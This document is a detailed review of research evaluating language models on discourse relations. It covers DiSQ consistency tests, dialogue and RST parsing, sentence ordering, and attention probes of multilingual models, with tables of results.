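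To check the choices, two graduate students in natural language processing judged 61 event pairs. They agreed on 85.2%, but their kappa was only 0.385. Miao and colleagues explain that most pairs were good and that people tend to say yes, which raises chance agreement. Chance agreement works out to about 76%, which makes their explanation reasonable but the 85.2% less impressive. More usefully, one student confirmed 96% of the pairs that the model had accepted, and the other confirmed 94%.

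That check was narrow, though. The pairs for each relation came from only one or two passages, so the 61 pairs represent at most 22 passages. Miao and colleagues also left out items that needed specialist knowledge, such as finance, although the PDTB consists of Wall Street Journal articles. The students judged only whether the intended relation held between two events. Nobody asked people the counterfactual and converse questions, so there is no human DiSQ score to compare with the models' scores.

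Such a check is most important for the counterfactual questions. If a passage supports two readings and the PDTB records only one, a good answer to a question about the other reading may be marked wrong.

### Results by model

The main test has 22,380 questions about 1,026 implicit relations from the PDTB test sections, covering 11 senses. A second test has 8,376 questions about 448 relations from English TED talks. Because the TED corpus is small, Miao and colleagues added explicit relations with their connectives deleted, though deleting a connective can change the relation.

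| Model | PDTB | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.414 | 0.528 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.325 | 0.355 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 0.253 | 0.252 |
| Wizard-Math | 0.234 | 0.204 |
| Wizard-Code | 0.225 | 0.207 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.206 | 0.258 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 0.174 | 0.168 |
| Wizard | 0.135 | 0.075 |
| Random answers | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.098 | 0.028 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.074 | 0.029 |

GPT-4 did best, with 41% of the ideal score on the PDTB. A model with about 75% on each of the three rates would get the same score, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4 understood 41% of the relations. To save money, Miao and colleagues ran the two GPT models on only about a fifth of the items.

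The other models are all based on LLaMA 2. Vicuna was further trained on people's conversations with GPT models, and it beat GPT-3.5 on both corpora. The two plain LLaMA 2 models scored below the random baseline, but they may not have been worse than guessing. A program that randomly answered "true" nine times out of ten would score 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.074, the same as LLaMA2-7B.

LLaMA2-13B-Chat scored twice the random baseline, mostly because its answers to converse questions matched 79% of the time. It answered "true" to 59% of the questions about the right relation, but also to 45% of those about wrong ones. The coin-tossing program that repeats its answers would have scored just as well. On the PDTB, only GPT-4 and Vicuna clearly scored higher than that program.

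The ranking of the open-weight models hardly changed when Miao and colleagues reworded the questions (average rank correlation 0.94), and the ranking was similar on the two corpora. So the test measures something stable, though a model's general tendency to answer "true" would also be stable.

### Results by relation

The table gives PDTB scores for the two best models. The last column is the number of passages behind each GPT-4 score.

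| Relation | GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | GPT-4's passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | 0.692 | 0.511 | 7 |
| Instantiation | 0.659 | 0.334 | 26 |
| Conjunction | 0.610 | 0.369 | 39 |
| Contrast | 0.567 | 0.513 | 3 |
| Level-of-detail | 0.481 | 0.462 | 37 |
| Substitution | 0.422 | 0.195 | 3 |
| Result | 0.351 | 0.353 | 21 |
| Equivalence | 0.192 | 0.000 | 9 |
| Reason | 0.119 | 0.200 | 40 |
| Concession | 0.053 | 0.087 | 13 |
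| Synchronous | 0.000 | 0.069 | 2 |

GPT-4's zero on Synchronous comes from two passages. On the TED talks it scored 0.592 on the same relation, from five.

The low scores on Concession may be due more to the question than to the models. The question is whether one event denies or contradicts the other, but in a concession both statements are true. In one example that Miao and colleagues wrote for the model that chooses the events, IBM begins shipping a plug-in card and later stops because of bugs. They count this as a denial, but a careful reader could well answer that stopping does not contradict having started.

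All ten models scored lower on Reason than on Result in the PDTB. (The paper's main text reverses this, but its tables and appendix both show Reason lower.) Both relations are causal, but the cause comes first in a Result and second in a Reason. The eight open-weight models also did worse when the second argument reported the earlier of two events. Vicuna scored 0.530 when the text followed the order of events and 0.354 when the text reversed that order. Relations are apparently easier for the models to recognize when the text follows the order of events.

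### Adding connectives, context and earlier answers

Miao and colleagues then gave three of the open-weight models extra information. In one test they inserted the PDTB annotators' connective at the start of Arg2, and in another they supplied the surrounding paragraph.

| Model | Arguments only | With connective | With paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.325 | 0.396 | 0.369 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 0.253 | 0.273 | 0.311 |
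| Wizard-Code | 0.225 | 0.264 | 0.253 |

Connectives helped all three models, but less than one might expect, given that a word like "because" nearly reveals the answer. Even Vicuna scored lower with connectives than GPT-4 did without them.

The gains from adding the paragraph as context are partly misleading. LLaMA2-13B-Chat improved on both targeted and counterfactual questions. But Wizard-Code, a model trained on computer code, accepted more right relations with the paragraph (46%, up from 33%) and also more wrong ones (33%, up from 20%), so the gap between them stayed at 13 points. Its score rose because it answered "true" more often, which brought its accuracy on the two kinds of question closer together.

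In a third test, the model received its earlier answer before the converse question. Consistency rose from 83% to 89% for Vicuna and from 82% to 99.8% for Wizard-Code, but fell from 79% to 70% for LLaMA2-13B-Chat. Miao and colleagues suggest that training on code had improved Wizard-Code's logical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Wizard-Code copied its earlier answer, which would make it consistent even if that answer was wrong.

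LLaMA2-13B-Chat seems to have reacted to individual words. It gave matching answers 98.6% of the time for "at the same time as", where the converse uses the same phrase, but only 26.5% of the time when "before" became "after". A rate so far below half suggests that it treated "before" and "after" as opposites and missed that the two events had also swapped places.

### Later models

There seem to be no published DiSQ scores for newer models. WING, the Singapore research group behind the test, has a project page called *Discourse and LLMs* that lists only the 2024 paper and the group's later work on circuits. Li and Carenini tested GPT-5-mini and other recent models on other tasks, and class DiSQ as work on whether answers are faithful.

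The closest recent evidence comes from *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026), which gave models 360 short narratives and asked for a grid showing how every event relates in time to every other. The grid covers each pair in both directions, so if one cell puts the interview before the job offer, the mirror cell must put the offer after the interview.

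| Model | Pairs with conflicting answers | Accuracy on the cells it answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.4% | 72.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 21.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 37.6% | 58.5% |

DeepSeek almost never contradicted itself, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong. GPT-6-Luna contradicted itself about twenty times as often and was nearly as accurate. This comparison is rough because the models left different cells blank. The researchers also used a program to make each model's answers consistent with as few changes as possible, which changed accuracy on the answered cells by at most 2.5 points. DeepSeek's accuracy still depended on the order in which events were presented. It got at least 91% of its before-and-after answers right, except when the story and the list of events both gave the later event first, where it got 74% right.

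This consistency test is easier than DiSQ in one respect, because the model writes both answers in a single response and can derive one from the other.

Newer models can still get a question wrong when it is reworded without changing its meaning. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave several models 350 logic questions in five versions each. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3%. o4-mini got all five right for 96.9%. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that turns premises such as "A is before B" into "B is after A". GPT-5's accuracy was 90.5% when the rewritten premises all came from the end of a chain of comparisons, and 82.8% when they were scattered along it. Neither test uses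 discourse relations, but both show that a model that scores well on one wording may answer another differently.

### What an inconsistent answer shows

If a model says the price changes are a reason for the frustration but then denies that the frustration is a result of them, one answer must be wrong. The first answer is still correct, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than it seemed.

A single good answer is often enough to show that a person understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways, so a small set of questions can rule them all out. For example, someone who says that price changes are the reason for an event would hardly deny that the event is their result. Models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't,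 in which case the same questions are weaker evidence of understanding. The models they tested defined concepts correctly 94% of the time but often could not apply them. When GPT-4o wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later had to classify it, the two answers conflicted about a third of the time.

However, inconsistency doesn't show that the correct answer was a guess, because the model may have mishandled the second question. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, found that some models worked out how B relates to A, then swapped the two in the final answer without reversing the relation. A model that makes this reporting error may have read the passage correctly. Some of DiSQ's converse questions are also awkwardly worded, such as "Is B provided more details by A?"

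Miao and colleagues compare this inconsistency to the "reversal curse", which *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes as a model's inability to infer "B is A" after training on "A is B". The comparison is inexact because DiSQ includes both events in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to retrieve anything from its training.

A model's answers can be consistent but inaccurate. For each pair of medical events, *Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency* (Kougia, Sedova and colleagues, 2024) asked models yes-or-no questions about five possible time relations, only one of which could hold. When Llama 2 70B got all five questions in one prompt, it accepted exactly one relation for 72% of the pairs, but its F1 was only 0.37. When it got the questions one at a time, it accepted exactly one relation for only 31% of the pairs,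 but its F1 was 0.62. Forcing the second set of answers to be consistent lowered F1 to 0.55, because it removed correct answers along with wrong ones.

The DiSQ score averages over all the passages before it multiplies, so it can't show whether a model was consistent about a particular passage, which one would want to know when judging the label for that passage. Suppose a model answers twelve questions on each of ten passages and makes twelve mistakes, two on targeted questions and ten on counterfactual ones, each in a different question-and-converse pair. Its score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65. The model may have made all its mistakes in two passages and handled the other eight perfectly, or it may have made at least one mistake in every passage. Under Gu and Chen's stricter rule, which gives credit only when every version is right, it would score 80% in the first case and zero in the second.

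## Relations in dialogues and whole documents

Most of the tests so far give the model two arguments that somebody has already marked as connected. In a conversation or an article, a reader also has to work out which parts belong together. Ten turns of a chat contain 45 possible pairs, and only some are linked. Researchers call this larger task discourse parsing. A parser takes a whole text and produces its structure, a graph in SDRT and a tree in RST.

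### From a chat to a graph

Suppose Mary types "Has anyone seen my keys?" in a group chat. Ben replies "No, sorry", Carla writes "Not me", and Mary ends with "Oh well". Both replies answer Mary's question, so Carla's links to the question rather than to Ben's reply just before it. "Oh well" acknowledges both replies, so it links to both. The example is modeled on one that Li and Carenini quote from STAC, a corpus of chats between players of an online board game. In that chat, one player asks for clay, three others have none, and the first player's "oh well" acknowledges all three replies.

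Now suppose a model links every turn to the one before it:

| Turns | Correct graph | Model's graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Question-answer pair | Question-answer pair |
| 0 and 2 | Question-answer pair | No link |
| 1 and 2 | No link | Continuation |
| 1 and 3 | Acknowledgement | No link |
| 2 and 3 | Acknowledgement | Comment |

Two of the model's three links are among the four in the correct graph, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and F1 for links is 0.57. The full score also requires the right label. Only the link between turns 0 and 1 meets both requirements, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/4, and F1 is 0.29. Dividing the full score by the link score gives the share of correctly found links that also have the right label, which is one half here.

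### Adding relations turn by turn

When researchers prompted ChatGPT without examples in 2024, it scored 20.0% on STAC links and 4.4% on the full measure. Li and Carenini instead had models build the graph one turn at a time. Each prompt contains the dialogue so far, the relations the model has already given, one new turn, and a list of 16 relation names without definitions. For Carla's reply, the right answer would be "QA_PAIR(0,2)". A program then adds the model's answer to the relations in the next prompt.

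When the model reaches "Oh well", the prompt therefore includes its earlier analysis of the two replies. This can help, because two answers to the same question are likely to get a joint response. But if the model has wrongly linked Carla's reply to Ben's, that mistake stays in every later prompt.

The table gives link and full scores on three corpora. Molweni consists of chats in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. In the Minecraft corpus, an "Architect" tells a "Builder" what to build, and the Builder's moves count as turns.

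| Model | STAC, link / full | Molweni, link / full | Minecraft, link / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, best prompt in 2024 | 59.9% / 25.3% | 63.7% / 23.8% | not reported |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.9% / 10.3% | 49.7% / 13.9% | 56.3% / 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% / 38.7% | 56.7% / 22.3% | 69.6% / 34.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 66.0% / 38.8% | 58.4% / 30.2% | 66.4% / 31.9% |
| Trained parser | 77.5% / 60.7% | 83.4% / 60.0% | 88.3% / 79.5% |

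The best prompted models find about two thirds of the links in STAC, but score below 40% when the relation labels must also be correct. The trained parser for STAC and Minecraft is a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the one for Molweni has 3 billion. *Improving Dialogue Discourse Parsing through Discourse-aware Utterance Clarification* (Fan, Li and Zhu, 2025) lists an even smaller trained parser, with 0.8 billion parameters, that scores 62.8% on STAC and 62.0% on Molweni.

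Li and Carenini credit incremental prompting with a gain of 7 to 13 points in full score over the earlier ChatGPT results. Much of that gain probably comes from using newer models, since GPT-4o mini did worse than ChatGPT had, even with the incremental prompt.

Labels seem to be a larger problem than links. On STAC, GPT-5-mini gave the right label to 59% of the links it found, compared with 78% for the trained parser. On Minecraft, the figures were 48% and 90%. People also find labels harder than links. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.72 on links and 0.58 on labels for STAC, and 0.91 and 0.56 for Molweni.

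GPT-5-mini's link score of 66% on Minecraft could be lower than that of a program that always links each turn to the previous one, though the evidence is only one excerpt from each corpus. In the twelve-turn Minecraft excerpt that Li and Carenini print, this program would find 11 of the 13 links and score 92%. In their STAC excerpt, it would find three of nine links and score 38%.

Some of those links also depend on the annotators' conventions. In the Minecraft excerpt, the Architect writes "Nice!" and then "Now remove the middle brick". The annotators linked the instruction to the praise, as a Result, and also to the announcement of the task. A reader who had not seen their rules might well make only the second link.

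### Supplying the correct earlier structure

Li and Carenini replaced the model's earlier relations with the correct ones to test whether early mistakes mislead it later on. They describe the improvement in its score as modest.

| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Own earlier relations, link / full | Correct earlier relations, link / full |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 66.0% / 38.8% | 67.0% / 39.9% |
| Molweni | 58.4% / 30.2% | 59.2% / 31.5% |
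| Minecraft | 66.4% / 31.9% | 69.1% / 46.3% |

On STAC and Molweni, supplying the correct earlier structure raised scores by only about one point, so accumulated mistakes explain little of the gap between the models and trained parsers. But on Minecraft, it raised the full scores of both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 by 14 points, although DeepSeek-R1's link score did not improve.

The correct relations seem to have helped the model mainly to choose labels. They show it how the annotators labelled earlier turns in the same dialogue, so they also work as examples. Minecraft dialogues are so repetitive that once a model has seen a label, it can reuse it for the rest of the game. Board-game chat is more varied, so earlier labels are a weaker guide to later ones.

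### GPT-5.5 and fine-tuned Llama on Japanese dialogue

*Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues, October 2026) gives stronger evidence that examples matter. The researchers tested whether parsers that work in English also work in Japanese, which had no SDRT corpus. To create one, they had GPT-5.1 translate STAC and the Minecraft corpus clause by clause and kept the original graphs. GPT-5.1 translated the Builder's moves inconsistently, so they used a fixed set of word substitutions for those. Three of the researchers, all native speakers, rated a sample of 20 Minecraft dialogues and gave average scores of 97, 88 and 89 out of 100, but their ratings of individual turns agreed poorly.

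They compared two kinds of parser. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and a version with extra training on Japanese, to parse dialogues turn by turn. Each model receives the new turn, up to 15 earlier ones, and the relations it has already predicted. They gave GPT-5.5 the whole dialogue at once, with zero, one or four complete annotated dialogues as examples. Their overall score is the average of the F1 scores for each relation, weighted by how common the relation is, so it is not comparable with BeDiscovER's figures.

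On the Japanese Minecraft corpus, both fine-tuned models scored 0.79. GPT-5.5 scored 0.41 without examples, 0.60 with one and 0.72 with four. The table shows the results for some of the 16 relations.

| Relation | Test examples | Fine-tuned Llama 3 | GPT-5.5, no examples | GPT-5.5, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation question | 159 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Result | 1,765 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
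| Acknowledgement | 792 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Narration | 693 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Elaboration | 720 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Correction | 403 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Continuation | 321 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Explanation | 16 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Conditional | 13 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Among relations with at least 100 test examples, fine-tuned Llama and GPT-5.5 given four examples did best on questions that check an instruction ("like that?") and on results. Both did worst on Continuation, which joins two turns on the same topic. Fine-tuned Llama never identified an Explanation or a Conditional correctly, probably because the training data contains so few of either.

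Narration, the most revealing case, means that events happen in the order described. In this corpus it often joins one instruction to the next across several turns. GPT-5.5 surely understands that one instruction follows another, yet it scored zero on Narration without examples, 0.17 with one example and 0.68 with four. Narration accounts for about half of GPT-5.5's overall gain between one example and four. A score of zero can therefore come entirely from a lack of information about what the annotators wanted.

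GPT-5.5 still trailed the fine-tuned models by seven points, but those models were trained on 288 dialogues and GPT-5.5 was given four. The evidence does not show whether more examples would close the gap.

English and Japanese scores were almost identical. The fine-tuned Llama scored 0.79 on Minecraft in both languages, and on STAC it scored 0.60 in English and 0.59 in Japanese. To find out why, Tomisaki and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models the correct earlier relations and then removed parts of the input. The Llama 3 parser for Japanese scored 0.81 with the full input, 0.75 with the words of all the earlier turns masked, and 0.47 with the words restored but the earlier relations removed.

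A parser can evidently do well on Minecraft while reading only the newest turn and a diagram of what came before, so a high score on this corpus is weaker evidence that a parser understands the dialogue. But people drew the diagram after reading the earlier turns, so it contains much of what those turns meant. The parser had also trained on inputs that included earlier relations, except at the start of each dialogue, so removing them may have made the drop to 0.47 larger.

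Deleting a single word, "demo" ("but"), from the Japanese text also lowered the F1 on Contrast from 0.73 to 0.11, and only 2 of 46 Contrast predictions remained. Some of those passages may no longer express a contrast without the word. Liu, Wan and Strube found that labels can change when English connectives are removed, but they saw this in only about a third of cases. Deleting four other connectives and three sentence-final particles hardly affected the scores for the relations they usually go with.

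Because the Japanese corpus is a translation with the English graphs attached, the similar scores say little about conversations that began in Japanese.

### Building a tree for a whole document

RST requires a complete tree, so a parser has to decide how every part of the text fits together. The sentence "Mary lost her keys, so she could not enter her office, and she worked in the library" has three units. A common type of parser reads them in order, at each step either taking in the next unit or joining the last two spans. Here it would take in the first two units and join them, since the lost keys explain why she was locked out. It would then take in the third and join it to the pair. At each join it also chooses the relation and which span is the nucleus.

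Three discourse units can form only two binary trees, but ten can form 4,862. The strictest score, Full, credits a span only if its boundaries, nucleus and relation are all correct.

*Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) compared three approaches on GUM and the main English RST corpus of Wall Street Journal articles: training encoders, fine-tuning large text generators to write out the tree, and prompting still larger models with five annotated documents. The table gives Full scores, first when the parser divided the text into units itself and then when it received the correct units.

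| Parser | News, own units | News, correct units | GUM, own units | GUM, correct units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder, 1 billion parameters | 52.0% | 56.5% | 46.3% | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 4, 31 billion | 55.1% | 57.2% | 43.9% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen 3.6, 27 billion | 54.9% | 57.3% | 46.4% | 49.7% |
| Prompted DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion | 28.2% | 25.2% | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| Prompted Qwen 3.5, 397 billion | 24.0% | 28.1% | 15.3% | 20.1% |

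The 55.1% on news is a new record for parsing from plain text. The previous best, 53.5%, came in 2025 from a parser that Chistova trained on 18 corpora in 11 languages. When parsers are given the correct units, the record is still the 58.1% that Maekawa and others reached in 2024 by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B. Progress has been slow even though the underlying models have improved greatly. Full scores on plain text ranged from 15% to 35% in Basque, German, Persian and Chinese, which have much less training data.

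Prompted models did far worse than an encoder with 150 million parameters. DeepSeek did badly partly because it produced invalid trees for 9 of the 38 news articles and got zero for each. Invalid trees can't explain Qwen 3.5's result, since Gessler and Zeldes used software that allowed it to write only valid ones.

As in dialogue, the prompted model, Qwen 3.5, had more trouble with the labels, including the choice of nucleus, than with the structure. Given correct units, it found 61% of the spans in the news articles and got everything right for 46% of those. The trained 1-billion-parameter encoder found 80% and got everything right for 71% of those.

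Every parser has trouble with large spans, where it must decide how whole paragraphs fit together. When given the correct units, all the trained parsers found more than 90% of the spans that join just two units. For spans of 9 to 16 units, the 1-billion-parameter encoder found 59% and the two large generators found between 50% and 54%.

Gessler and Zeldes also tested whether encoders outperform text generators of the same size. They used Ettin, a family of models that has an encoder and a generator at each size, both trained on the same text. At 1 billion parameters, the encoder scored 56.5% on news with correct units, and the generator scored 44.4%. This supports the idea that reading in both directions helped RoBERTa beat a much larger Llama model at labelling implicit relations.

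In *RAG-RST*, Sediqin and Argamon (2026) argue that language models already recognize the relations and lack only knowledge of the annotators' conventions. For each pair of units from the news corpus, they retrieved similar labelled pairs from GUM and added them to the prompt of a Llama 3 8B model that had not been fine-tuned. With 50 examples, F1 rose from 0.738 to 0.788 on relations and from 0.794 to 0.846 on choosing the nucleus.

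The argument is plausible, but this evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The relation score with 20 examples was 0.728, slightly below the score with none. The examples also come from a corpus with a different set of relations from the one the model had to choose from, so they are an odd way to teach it the right conventions. Sediqin and Argamon report a Full score of 67.4% for whole trees, but their measure is more generous than the one Gessler and Zeldes use because it also gives credit for single units. Their lead over earlier parsers may partly come from comparing scores on different measures.

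### Putting shuffled sentences in order

Sentence ordering requires a sense of how a whole text fits together but uses no relation labels. Li and Carenini gave models the shuffled sentences of a text and asked for the original order. The strictest score is the share of texts with every sentence in the right place. Random ordering gets a five-sentence text right less than 1% of the time.

| Texts | GPT-5-mini, perfect order | Best trained model, perfect order | GPT-5-mini, pairs in the right order |
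|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories (ROC) | 75.7% | 89.1% | 95.9% |
| Computational linguistics abstracts | 66.3% | 73.9% | 94.5% |
| Machine learning abstracts (NeurIPS) | 58.6% | 61.2% | 95.2% |
| arXiv abstracts | 55.0% | 62.6% | 91.9% |
| Stories about photographs (SIND) | 35.0% | 55.6% | 82.7% |
| Film plots from Wikipedia | 23.0% | 25.8% | 87.9% |
| Research grant abstracts (NSF) | 17.8% | 30.6% | 81.2% |

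GPT-5-mini, again at high effort, restored three quarters of the everyday stories perfectly. It came within a few points of the best trained model on several kinds of text, but trailed by almost 30 points on relation labels.

GPT-5-mini's results fell steadily as texts got longer. Beyond 17 sentences, it never restored the whole order and put only about 15% of sentences in the right position, compared with 30% to 40% for trained models. But in long texts, a single mistake can lower these scores a lot. If a model moves the first sentence to the end and keeps the others in order, every sentence is in the wrong position. The last column of the table gives the share of sentence pairs that are in the right order relative to each other, which would be 50% by chance. On film plots, GPT-5-mini put 40% of sentences in the right position but 88% of pairs in the right order, so it recovered the rough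 order of the story.

### What good ordering shows

One explanation for the contrast is that models follow how a text develops but haven't learned the labels. A model can find the correct order from the text itself, without an annotation manual. This explanation fits GPT-5.5's sudden improvement on Narration.

A model might also order sentences using cues that have little to do with discourse relations. In one of the everyday stories printed by Li and Carenini, Tom lends a friend his phone. The other sentences include "The friend kept using it" and "He kept draining the battery." The sentence that introduces Tom, the friend and the phone has to come first, and "The friend" probably comes before "He". Those two cues reduce the 120 possible orders of the five sentences to 12, and the model doesn't need to know why a phone's battery might run down to use them. Scientific abstracts also offer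 such cues, since they usually move from a problem to a method to results, and a sentence that begins "This finding" is unlikely to come first.

Cues don't always determine the order of a story's sentences. In this story's original order, Tom gets the phone back "way later", and then it dies "shortly after". But the phone could just as well have died while the friend had it, so a model that understood the story perfectly might still choose the other order and be marked wrong.

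Memorization is a more serious problem in sentence ordering than in relation labelling, because the original text is the answer. A model trained on an arXiv abstract has already seen its sentences in the right order. Li and Carenini suggest that exposure to similar texts in training may have helped GPT-5-mini with the abstracts. Testing a model on texts written after its training would remove this advantage. Replacing pronouns with names and deleting phrases such as "shortly after" would show how much of the remaining score depends on surface cues.

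The two abilities may also be less separate than the scores suggest. Across the seven reasoning models that Li and Carenini compared, results on sentence ordering and dialogue parsing had a correlation of 0.98, the highest of any two tasks in the benchmark. This doesn't prove that both tasks draw on the same skill, because seven models of very different sizes would produce high correlations on almost any two language tasks, and the lowest in the benchmark was 0.73. But ordering five sentences may be an easier test of the same skill. A pair of models in which one was better at ordering and the other at parsing would be stronger evidence that the abilities are separate.

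## What is found inside the models

Most of the tests so far judge a model by its answers, so a wrong label could mean that the model failed to recognise the relation, or that it recognised the relation but matched it to the wrong label in the annotators' scheme. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, on those numbers to test what information they carry. They can also change some of the numbers and see how the output changes, to find the circuit that causes a particular behaviour.

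Understanding both methods requires a rough picture of how a model works. A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. For every token, each head assigns scores that add up to 1 to that token and the earlier ones. These scores determine how much information the token receives from each. Each layer also has a block that processes every token separately, so only the attention heads move information between tokens.

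### Turning attention into a short list of numbers

If a model uses the first argument when it processes the second, attention must carry the information across. Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, therefore looked for discourse relations in the attention scores. They ran whole documents through each model and reduced the scores to three numbers per head for each pair of arguments. Writing X(k, l) for a head's score between tokens k and l, these are:

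D1 = max X(k, l), with both tokens in the first argument

D2 = max X(k, l), with both tokens in the second argument

C = max X(k, l), with one token in each argument

Suppose a document contains "Mary fell. She cried." and one head produces these scores:

| Attention from | to "Mary" | to "fell" | to "She" | to "cried" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.2 | | | |
| "fell" | 0.5 | 0.1 | | |
| "She" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
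| "cried" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The rows add up to less than 1 because the rest of the attention goes to earlier text in the document. This head contributes three numbers, which are its highest scores within the first argument (0.5), within the second (0.3) and between the two (0.7). Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 3,072 numbers for each pair of arguments.

The probe turns this list, *a*, into a score for each of 17 classes:

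y = σ(W₂ tanh(W₁a + b₁) + b₂)

Training adjusts the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, while tanh and σ are fixed functions that squeeze numbers into a limited range. The language model's weights stay the same.

The probe receives only the numbers, not the words. In the example, it receives 0.7 without knowing that this is the score from "She" to "Mary", so it cannot simply learn that "because" goes with causes. Some heads may still react distinctively to "because", however, and the DISRPT data mixes explicit and implicit relations, so good performance does not show that the probe can detect implicit ones.

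### Larger models and multilingual models

Eichin and colleagues probed 23 models on the 2023 DISRPT data, which covers 13 languages. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 26 datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 0.6 billion | 38.1% |
| BLOOM | 7 billion | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 56.9% |
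| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 50.1% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 56.1% |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 51.6% |
| Aya-23 | 8 billion | 52.1% |
| Aya-23 | 35 billion | 58.2% |

Accuracy generally rises with model size, but the best result comes from Aya-23 35B, a multilingual model half the size of the largest ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that multilingual training also matters. They note that Phi-4, which officially supports only English, is less accurate than the similarly sized Qwen2.5 14B.

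Phi-4 also trails on six of the seven English datasets, which weakens that comparison. On average it trails by about 2 points in English and 3 in the other languages, so most of the gap must have another cause. BLOOM, which was built to be multilingual, performed worst of all.

For comparison, Eichin and colleagues trained DisCoDisCo, which won the DISRPT relation task in 2021, on the same data and classes. A single version trained on all 26 datasets averaged 47.9%, about 10 points below the best probe, even though the probe never receives the words. When they trained a separate version for each dataset, DisCoDisCo averaged 65.7%, which is 7.5 points above the best probe. The probe's lead over the single version therefore reflects the difficulty of combining 26 datasets in one small encoder as much as it reflects how much the probes can extract.

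### Transfer between languages

Eichin and colleagues also trained probes on Aya-23 35B using one language at a time and tested them on the others. The table compares three kinds of training for some of the languages.

| Test language | Probe trained on that language | Probe trained on English only | Probe trained on all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 61.4% | 48.2% | 64.7% |
| Spanish | 53.7% | 49.0% | 61.3% |
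| French | 49.0% | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Turkish | 46.9% | 37.3% | 53.8% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 60.6% | 39.6% | 62.6% |
| Basque | 39.9% | 24.8% | 39.3% |
| Thai | 86.6% | 22.4% | 83.4% |
| Italian | 47.1% | 16.4% | 50.9% |

A probe trained only on English examples did nearly as well on Spanish and French as probes trained on those languages. Aya's attention must therefore work somewhat similarly for, say, a condition in English and a condition in Spanish. The comparison favors English a little, since more than half of the data is in English and less than 2% is in Spanish.

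Transfer to Italian and Thai was poor. Distance between languages cannot fully explain this, because Italian is closely related to Spanish. The corpora also differ. The Thai one, for example, contains only explicit relations from news text, so its mix of classes may be very different from that of the English data used to train the probe.

### Middle layers and difficult classes

Eichin and colleagues trained separate probes on each of Aya's 40 layers to locate this information in the model. Accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. In later layers it fell by 5 to 10% for the Romance and Germanic languages, and by almost half for Turkish and Thai, before recovering somewhat at the very end.

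The probe results suggest that languages are most alike in the middle layers. This fits a proposal by other researchers that multilingual models convert text into a shared, English-like form there and convert it back near the output. However, the fall in accuracy in the later layers does not show that those layers have lost the information. It may have moved into the vectors that the layers pass along, which the probes do not receive.

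The probes also recognized some relations much more accurately than others. These figures come from Eichin and colleagues' error table for the Aya probe trained on all the languages.

| Class | What it covers | Test items | Identified correctly | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Sources of statements | 864 | 91% | Elaboration (4%) |
| Elaboration | Added detail | 6,830 | 73% | Structuring (6%) |
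| Adversative | Contrasts and concessions | 2,154 | 70% | Elaboration (7%) |
| Causal | Causes and results | 2,070 | 47% | Elaboration (17%) |
| Explanation | Reasons and justifications | 761 | 24% | Elaboration (31%) |
| Comparison | Similarities | 303 | 17% | Adversative (47%) |

Across all test items, the probe was right about 62% of the time, compared with 27% for a program that always answers "Elaboration". It did best on Attribution, which verbs such as "said" usually signal. It labelled Explanation items as Elaboration more often than as Explanation. Eichin and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle when a relation requires implicit reasoning.

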